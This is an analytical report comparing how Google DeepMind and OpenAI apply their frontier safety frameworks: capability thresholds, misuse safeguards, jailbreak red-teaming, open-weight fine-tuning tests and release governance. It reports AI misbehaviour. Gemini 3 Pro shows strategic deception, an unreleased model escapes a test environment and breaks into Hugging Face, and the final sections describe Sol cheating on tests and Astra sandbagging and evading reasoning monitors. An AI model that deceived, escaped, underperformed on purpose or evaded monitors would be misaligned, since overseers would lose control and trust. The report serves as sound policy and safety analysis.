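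One outside study was run by a named organisation, Panoplia Laboratories. In this randomised trial, novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to a biological threat, some with language models and some with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. This kind of evidence could fill the gap in the cyber argument, because it measures what people can do with a model's help. The trial was of limited value for Gemini 3 Pro because it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google cited preliminary results without numbers.

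### How "no CCL reached" ends the inquiry

Once Google decides that a model is below every threshold, the framework's one-sentence inability argument is enough, and Google doesn't have to write a safety case or show that the safeguards work.

Google still gave Gemini 3 Pro safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse as a precaution, and wrote that in the cyber domain they "substantially reduce the risk posed". It published no supporting measurements, and its own rules didn't require any. Not requiring them is sensible for a weak model, but less so for one that has solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, because if the experts are wrong about the CCL, there is no second public argument to rely on.

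Google applied the same reasoning when outside testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. It accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. The scores support that assessment of its abilities. Google also found transcripts in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but no sign that it had underperformed on purpose.

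According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry about the card on the tracker ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also above the cyber alert threshold but below the CCL, and Google kept its safeguards in place. ConductAtlas summarises Google's reasoning as a "safety buffer", which a model has if it stays below the alert threshold. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all lacked a buffer in cybersecurity, and Google accepted each based on a further judgement by its experts.

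An alert threshold is somewhat less useful as a warning once four models have triggered it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company update an alert threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still distant from the CCL. This is a reasonable way to correct a threshold set too low, but the people who judge whether a model is distant from the CCL also decide whether the company must produce a safety case.

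### Gemini 4 Argon

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Because these users have access without guardrails, Google can't rely on refusals to keep the arrangement safe. Its safety argument would have to depend mainly on choosing the users well and keeping their access secure.

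Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Argon is more than three times as long as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections on coverage and on robustness to jailbreaks, for both cyberattacks and weapons. Google had described its safeguards for Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro in general terms, so this chapter addresses the largest gap in the earlier documents. No heading in the misuse chapters refers to a safety case.

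The headings in the part on AI research state that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that Argon is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had based its conclusion on five short research tasks. Version 3.1 of the framework also allows Google to use evidence of its own progress, on the reasoning that other groups are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does.

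Evidence from real work is better than a handful of exercises, but it comes later. A model reaches the first acceleration threshold only after it has substantially sped up AI progress, and no test before internal use can establish that. The company could therefore discover that it needed a safety case for large parts of its internal research only after the model had been doing that research for some time.

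The Argon report's list of key assumptions is part of an 11-page "holistic assessment" of the risk of losing control of the model. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* had suggested in the spring that Google explain the overall level of risk from its models, as Anthropic had begun to do in its Risk Reports. The assessment comes closer to this than a table of CCLs marked "not reached" does.

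## What did OpenAI publish once its models were rated High?

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks by itself. It published a summary of the Safeguards Report for that release, with a threat model, test results for most of the safeguards and a list of remaining risks. That was much more than Google published about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a few weeks later. But OpenAI has kept the full report internal, and it didn't say in the summary how much risk it was willing to accept.

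### Treating a model as High

In June 2025, OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold soon (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its test for High in biology. As a precaution, it still treated the launch as High. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model over it without any one of them looking important.

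The evidence on the agent's abilities was mixed. OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse requests. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but lower than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, asked the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience. But they also found errors that could set such people back by months, and thought beginners would still lack practical skills.

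### The threat model and the safeguards

OpenAI planned for two paths to severe harm. In the first, which defines the framework's High threshold, a novice gets help obtaining or making a known biological threat and using it. In the second, an expert gets help with known threats. The High threshold doesn't cover experts, but OpenAI's advisers had raised the concern, and the company addressed it before launch.

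OpenAI and outside specialists then mapped the stages of an attack and marked the critical steps. A step was critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, several kinds of attacker would have to take it, and AI would help greatly with it. They concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. Much of OpenAI's argument depends on this conclusion, and Google reasoned the same way about Deep Think.

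The safeguards come in four layers:

- **Training.** The model learns to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and to give no detailed, usable instructions on biology that could serve either good or harmful ends.
- **Monitoring.** A fast classifier picks out content about biology and passes it to a reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the response. The two monitors cover all of the agent's traffic.
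- **Enforcement.** Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse and ban accounts, and OpenAI may notify the police in extreme cases.
- **Repair.** A team fixes jailbreaks that turn up after release, including those that researchers report for a reward.

OpenAI published these results for the first three:

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Difficult prompts from expert red-teamers | 87.9% safe responses |
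| Training | Adversarial prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe responses |
| Topic classifier | Text representative of ordinary traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of its alarms were correct |
| Enforcement | Two days of red-team traffic | Every active red-teamer reached the human review queue, and staff banned their accounts |

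A monitor's recall is the share of dangerous content it catches. The reasoning monitor checks only what the classifier passes on, so if their misses were independent, their combined recall would be about 80% (0.960 × 0.838). On 1,000 difficult prompts, the model would give 121 unsafe answers, and the monitors would miss about 24 of them.

OpenAI didn't make this calculation, and it would have been a poor estimate because the three figures come from different sets of prompts. The reasoning monitor's set also deliberately included cases its predecessor had misclassified, so its recall on ordinary attempts is probably higher. But OpenAI offered no other way to calculate the remaining risk from the test results.

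Readers also can't easily tell whether 83.8% was a good result. OpenAI's framework requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the system card gives none for the reasoning monitor or the training. The only target it gives for these layers is for the classifier, which OpenAI set to catch at least 95% of biology content. OpenAI published that target along with the result and didn't connect it to a tolerable amount of harm. People outside the company couldn't have known before the tests what would count as failure, and they still don't know for most of the safeguards.

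### Red-teaming and outside tests

Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous help from an early version of the product. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It didn't publish the thresholds or say how many of the 16 led to fixes, so readers can't tell how much the red-teaming improved the safeguards.

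FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three weaknesses, each of which defeated some but not all layers of defence. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still found the agent more resistant than comparable models.

The UK's AI Security Institute found the most serious flaws. According to OpenAI, the institute had been testing its biological safeguards since May, with access that an ordinary attacker would not have. This included helpful-only models, the monitors' written reasoning and the option of having some protections switched off. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks, each of which worked on many different harmful requests. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system to test.

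The seven attacks found and fixed are evidence that the testing was serious, but weaker evidence that few attacks remained, because OpenAI didn't publish how many the institute found in each round. Counts of four, two, one and zero over the four rounds would suggest that the testers were running out of attacks to find, while one, two, two and two would suggest that a fifth round would find more.

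OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helped novices. People with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT agent. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and found none, but a smaller benefit remains possible. The improvement on the first topic works out at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and with so few participants the true effect could be twice that.

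### The argument behind the release

OpenAI's framework lets a Safeguards Report rely on one or more claims about malicious users. For the agent, OpenAI claimed robustness and a version of usage monitoring that it called "enforcement". It also claimed "access control", by which it meant protecting the helpful-only model from theft. In the framework, the similar-sounding claim of trust-based access is about the trustworthiness of users. Put together, the argument for release has six steps:

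1. The threat model covers the important ways to cause severe biological harm with the agent.
2. Each of them takes weeks or months of persistent questioning.
3. To keep getting answers for that long, an attacker would need a universal jailbreak that defeats both the model and the monitors.
4. Such a jailbreak is hard to find, and OpenAI would soon discover and fix any that became public.
5. Someone who kept trying would probably lose their account before causing severe harm.
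6. Nobody can steal a version of the model without the safeguards.

OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It states most of the steps behind this conclusion, so a critic can dispute them one by one. This brings the system card closer to a safety case than anything Google had published about misuse by then.

The first two steps rely on expert judgment. OpenAI describes how it consulted the experts but gives no data on how long an attack would take. It names developments that could change its view, such as worsening relations between countries, more capable public models and changes in the regulation of contract laboratories.

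The red-teaming only partly supports the fourth step. OpenAI relies on its repair team and its rewards for researchers to deal with jailbreaks that become public, but an attacker has good reason to keep a jailbreak private. Enforcement is meant to cover that case, and the evidence for it is the two-day exercise. OpenAI doesn't say whether the red-teamers tried to avoid detection, for instance by spreading their questions over several accounts.

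The sixth step has the least support. OpenAI's framework requires security controls that meet its High standard, but *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique written the week after the release, points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put them in place. The critique adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it, and that OpenAI said nothing about the risk of misalignment.

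OpenAI acknowledged that some risks remained. Someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, OpenAI's policy might set the wrong limits, dangerous details might appear briefly while the agent was working, and the planned programme for trusted users might fail to keep its less restricted version safe. OpenAI called each of these risks limited or sufficiently minimised, but did not estimate how likely it was.

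In one case, OpenAI's evidence doesn't fit the risk. OpenAI considered whether users could collect dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions, and judged the risk low because the novices in its study had gained little. But those novices had an hour per quiz, while a real attacker would spend weeks or months, according to OpenAI's threat model.

### GPT-5 and the API

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in August 2025, but for a different reason. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model was still close to reaching the threshold and that the rating was mainly meant to prepare the organisation for later, more capable updates. The card again summarises an internal Safeguards Report, and much of the summary repeats the one for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI used the same monitors and didn't test them again, so the 83.8% figure comes from the earlier tests.

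The red-teaming was better designed, because OpenAI now checked how the monitor handled requests that had got past the model. On a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six techniques and examined ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors. Separately, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three produced information of practical use for a weapon, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked those too.

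These results address the problem of safeguards that fail together, but 60 examples of six techniques reveal little about a seventh.

The AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the attack would have triggered many alerts and eventually lost their account. It was therefore falling back on enforcement instead of robustness, as its framework allows. But this argument applies mainly to the person who develops a jailbreak, and much less to someone who gets a finished one from a friend and needs far fewer attempts. OpenAI's list of remaining risks also referred to "previously unknown" jailbreaks, although the company now knew of one.

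GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High in biology that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT user directly, but when a request comes through the API, it may know only which company's app the person is using. It introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each of their users, so that it can investigate or block one user without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI would recommend the identifier after seeing repeated harmful requests, and might withdraw access from developers who declined to use it. The company added the API to its list of remaining risks.

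### From biology to cybersecurity

AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. These safeguards built on those OpenAI had developed for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February.

OpenAI could not reuse its biology argument unchanged for cybersecurity. An attacker who wants a pathogen may need help for months, but a hacker may need only one working exploit, which a capable model could supply in a single session. OpenAI would then have less time to notice and ban the hacker. Security staff also ask for much the same help as criminals, so a monitor that blocks every dangerous answer would block much legitimate work.

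OpenAI was more definite about capability by the time of GPT-6 Astra. It first announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, and explained that earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed at High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra met the Critical threshold and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model itself. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model.

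OpenAI now also revises its system cards after release. OpenAI's (2026) change notes to Astra's card list new versions of some alignment tests on 22 September and, a week later, an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. Under the framework, a significant new feature can make an existing Safeguards Report out of date, so it makes sense to cover these agents separately.

### gpt-oss: arguing that a model is too weak

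None of these safeguards would protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because people can train away its refusals and run it without monitors, and OpenAI has no account to ban. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. It argued that even an attacker who retrained the larger one for harm could not bring it up to High, which is an inability argument, although OpenAI didn't call it one.

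In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the claim by training gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to find errors in laboratory procedures, among other skills. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

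The resulting model was weaker than o3 on nearly every internal test. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one benchmark, scored lower on the others, and remained below human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it scored slightly below o3 on professional-level challenges and could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

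The argument depends on three premises: o3 was below High, the retrained gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, and real attackers could not do much better than OpenAI's researchers. Wallace and colleagues supported the third premise by using OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match. They admitted that their training data were limited and their tools basic, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker can also keep trying as methods improve, because nobody can withdraw the released weights.

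The premise that o3 falls short of High is harder to check, because the public doesn't know the threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before release, noted that o3 had exceeded the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the decision seemed to depend heavily on it. METR asked for clear criteria for High and an explanation of why ProtocolQA was among them. OpenAI replied that the test measured an ability the others missed, and that it reached its decisions through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

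OpenAI responded better to the practical suggestions. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test with material that isn't available online. A review like this can improve an experiment a lot, but this one wasn't an independent verdict on the release. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

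OpenAI's second argument was that gpt-oss would add little marginal risk, because other open models already scored nearly as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues noted that they hadn't retrained those other models for harm, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. They also warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could gradually bring open models up to High.

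### The price of precaution

That warning resembles OpenAI's reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High, but OpenAI found gpt-oss to be below High. It treated GPT-5 as High in the same month, although GPT-5 and the retrained gpt-oss both performed at about the level of o3 in SecureBio's tests.

The two decisions are technically consistent, because OpenAI never found that GPT-5 had reached the threshold. The retrained gpt-oss had also done worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. But precaution was much easier for GPT-5. OpenAI could add safeguards and release it, whereas treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant cancelling the release, since users can remove most safeguards from an open model. OpenAI was therefore more cautious about GPT-5, which it could still fix or withdraw after release.

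Treating a borderline model as High is still a good precaution when the model stays on the company's servers. The company no longer needs an inability argument, and it can try out its safeguards before they become essential. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends the practice to other developers. NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

The drawback is that the capability question remains unanswered. Under OpenAI's framework, SAG should weigh a model's capability together with its safeguards, because the harm from an unsafe answer depends on how useful the answer is. A rate of 24 unsafe answers per 1,000 difficult prompts might be tolerable if the agent could barely help a novice, but even one might be too many if it could guide a novice through a whole attack. Google did answer the capability question for Deep Think after its release. OpenAI's novice study could not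 answer it for ChatGPT agent, because the participants used the version with its safeguards on. A laboratory trial with the helpful-only model would come much closer.

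## Can a weak case stop a release?

If a Safeguards Report is weak, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may decline to recommend releasing the model, but OpenAI's leadership can release it anyway. Google DeepMind's written framework gives its reviewers a firmer veto, though the company doesn't name them. In 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of one model and shelved another, citing a security incident and test results.

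### Who has the last word?

Once SAG has read the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, it can do one of three things under OpenAI's framework:

- If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, it recommends deployment.
- If it isn't sure, it asks for more tests of the safeguards.
- If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it recommends better ones or different terms of release.

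OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has to be confident before it recommends deployment, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. None of its options is simply to recommend against release, though it could come close by asking for safeguards that nobody knows how to build. Under the framework, SAG should also keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final "go/no-go decisions" and accepts any residual risk. It also appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can decide without SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so SAG can't delay a decision by withholding its view. This clause sensibly keeps a divided committee from holding up an urgent fix for weeks, but it also lets leadership bypass SAG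 when there is plenty of time and the group has serious doubts. OpenAI could have prevented long delays by giving SAG a deadline instead.

The board is above the CEO, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary". However, the framework doesn't require anyone to show the committee a Safeguards Report before release, or to tell it when leadership has overruled SAG. A reversal would do little good if OpenAI had already released the model's weights.

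Employees are a less formal check. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and staff can ask for a summary and report suspected violations. If the CEO overruled SAG, some employees would therefore probably know. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a deployment but not SAG's dissent.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for defining how it makes go/no-go decisions. It credited the company with considering the risk that remains after safeguards, but found no mention of a management risk committee. The score is fair for having a procedure, but it doesn't reflect the fact that only the board can overrule the CEO before a release.

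Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's filibuster clause. Its "governance function" has to find the residual risk acceptable, and the framework gives nobody the power to overrule that decision. Read literally, this is a veto. But the company describes its governance in a single paragraph. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but doesn't explain who settles an escalated dispute. If the chief executive does, the two companies have much the same system.

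### Pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards

Both companies may consider competitors' models when they judge their own, on the reasoning that a release adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and have evidence that they are.

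The public announcement is the most important of these three conditions because it would let outsiders object. But whenever SAG judges a set of safeguards, it also takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", and none of the three conditions applies to that judgement. SAG could therefore find mediocre safeguards sufficient because a competitor's are worse, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered a requirement.

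When assessing misuse, Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards. If one has, Google DeepMind considers its own release "less likely to materially increase risk". It does not promise to announce that it has relied on this argument or to share evidence about the other model.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because attackers can try more than one model. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. If 1,000 attackers try both models and the outcomes are independent, about 406 succeed:

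1,000 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.99) = 406

Now suppose OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop 61%. They are still more protective than the rival's, but about 634 attackers succeed:

1,000 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.61) = 634

If the same attackers would get past both models' safeguards, the second model adds nothing to the total of 400. The marginal risk depends on how many of the same attackers can get past both sets of safeguards, which comparing the safeguards' strength doesn't reveal. OpenAI's first condition would require someone to address this before the company lowered a requirement, while Google's framework leaves it to whoever writes the assessment.

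Google DeepMind's framework has two further exceptions. The one for low-risk deployments is fairly harmless, because the company still needs its reviewers' approval. The other concerns security. A model at a threshold normally needs the recommended level of protection against theft, or another adequate level, but the company can waive this if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights "outweigh the risks". It must still find the misuse risk acceptable. This is the only place where the framework lets benefits directly offset a missing protection, and it doesn't explain how to weigh them.

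### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework binds nobody. The paper uses affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do with it. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by whether each one requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. Of these, only demands and refusals are impossible to work around.

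They reached three conclusions about version 2:

1. It requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none.
2. It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capability for severe harm.
3. It allows the CEO to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The first conclusion is partly about how many kinds of risk the framework covers. OpenAI's tracked categories correspond to only a few of the 24 catalogued in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Some of the others, such as environmental harm and unequal performance across groups, could reasonably be left out of a framework about sudden mass casualties. The study acknowledges that OpenAI tests for several of the other risks elsewhere.

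OpenAI wrote in its framework that every covered model "undergoes" its automated evaluations before deployment, which in ordinary English is a requirement. Coggins and colleagues still claim that the framework requires nothing, because the CEO controls the staff and the budget, and the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The PDF argument is too broad, since it would apply to every company policy. They also apply it inconsistently, because they classify the filibuster clause, which is in the same PDF, as a refusal, the strongest kind of provision.

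They base their second conclusion on OpenAI's decision to drop the terms "low" and "medium". On their own scale, dropping them looks more like allowing these deployments than encouraging them. Their example, OpenAI's o1 model, also came out under the previous framework.

The third conclusion is much better supported. Version 2 prohibits deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards and doesn't explicitly allow the CEO to break this rule. But the CEO decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, can reject SAG's answer or not ask for one, and may accept "any residual risks". A CEO could therefore release a model over SAG's objection without breaking the rule, by judging its safeguards sufficient.

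Coggins and colleagues are less convincing when they add that the CEO, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions. They cite a 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which doesn't show who led it when they wrote in late 2025. The board's power to reverse a decision is therefore a stronger constraint than they suggest, although it only works if the board finds out in time.

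OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does little to change this. In it, OpenAI says its practices may "go beyond current legal requirements", and where they do, the company mostly has to enforce its rules on itself.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A requirement can also fail to stop a release because people disagree about when it applies. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. In early 2026, a dispute arose over whether GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in this category, met the requirement.

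OpenAI's wording supports two readings. The threshold table lists the misalignment safeguards as an unconditional requirement, so on a strict reading every model with High cyber capability needs them. The neighbouring column, which explains the risk, refers to models that could get around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so on a lenient reading only models that also have that autonomy need the safeguards.

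The strict reading fits the text better, because the condition about autonomy appears only in the explanation. But the purpose of the safeguards supports the lenient reading, since a model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to escape. The lenient reading also fits the framework's suggestion of a separate misalignment report for High models with long-range autonomy. That report would add less if all models with High cyber capability already needed the safeguards.

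OpenAI made SAG responsible for deciding whether the framework covers a given model, but it didn't assign anyone to settle what a requirement means, which leaves that question to the people who want to use the model. A safety case would have made the dispute over meaning less important, because its author would have to explain why this model could not escape its controls. An author who argued that the model had too little autonomy to escape would need to present evidence, which a reviewer could reject.

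### The halt rule and Astra

OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule for Critical models. The company must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework doesn't contain such a standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

The rule became relevant in August 2026. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night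 before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in a different model, Astra.

OpenAI did not halt Astra's development at that point, but it paused the internal activities that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments, limited network access and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework used the word "halt" rather than "slow", but OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical.

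By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and described the new monitoring in some detail:

- Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators.
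- The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble.
- If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.
- The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

This is closer to a standard than most of what OpenAI has published, because it has numbers that a system could fail to meet. An obvious weakness is that an agent that can break into well-protected computers could do a lot in an hour, so the isolation has to hold until staff respond.

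On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

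#### Did OpenAI follow its rule?

OpenAI can argue that it complied with its framework, which required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards. By the time it declared Astra Critical, it had specified many. It had also started slowing down nearly four weeks before that formal finding, and had accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. The timing was difficult. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just insisted that it didn't need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings.

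The argument is still a little too convenient, because OpenAI controlled when it specified its safeguards and when it announced any Critical finding. A company that always specifies its safeguards first will never have to halt. The framework would have been stricter if "cannot rule out" had been enough to trigger the rule, as it was for Google DeepMind's old Instrumental Reasoning levels. OpenAI could have read its rule that way, since it had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. With Astra, it tightened security as if the model might be Critical but let part of the work continue.

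The missing Critical standard is a bigger problem. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It gave no measure of success for these goals, so it judged whether its safeguards were good enough for a Critical model without a published standard specific enough to show if they fell short.

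### On what terms did OpenAI release Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after it announced the Critical finding. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work further, first to a small group of testers and then to vetted defenders. The Critical finding changed who could use which abilities, but delayed the general release by only a few weeks.

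The case for release had two parts, one covering misuse by attackers and one covering harmful actions by the model itself. On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring were meant to deal with the rest. OpenAI also made the model more cautious with users it considered high-risk. It did not combine these figures to estimate how many attacks would get through all these safeguards.

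To address the risk that the model itself would misbehave, OpenAI relied mainly on alignment. It took the hardest tasks from the kind of test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

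*GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objected strongly to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from statistics on mundane tasks. That is a good objection to the coding result, because a model could behave well in 54,000 ordinary tasks and still misbehave in a rare, high-stakes one. The tests that gave the model a chance to cheat are better evidence, but only if it didn't recognise them as tests.

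OpenAI's second layer, a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning, had become less reliable. The company reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to, Astra could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI still considered the safeguards sufficient, largely because Astra had been told to do these things and otherwise respected restrictions more often than Sol.

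That reasoning can be right, but it leaves the two layers less independent than they seem. The monitor is there in case the alignment tests are wrong about the model. If the tests are wrong, Astra may have a reason to hide what it is doing, and OpenAI had just found that it could. OpenAI listed this weakness among the most important facts about the launch but did not consider it serious enough to stop the launch.

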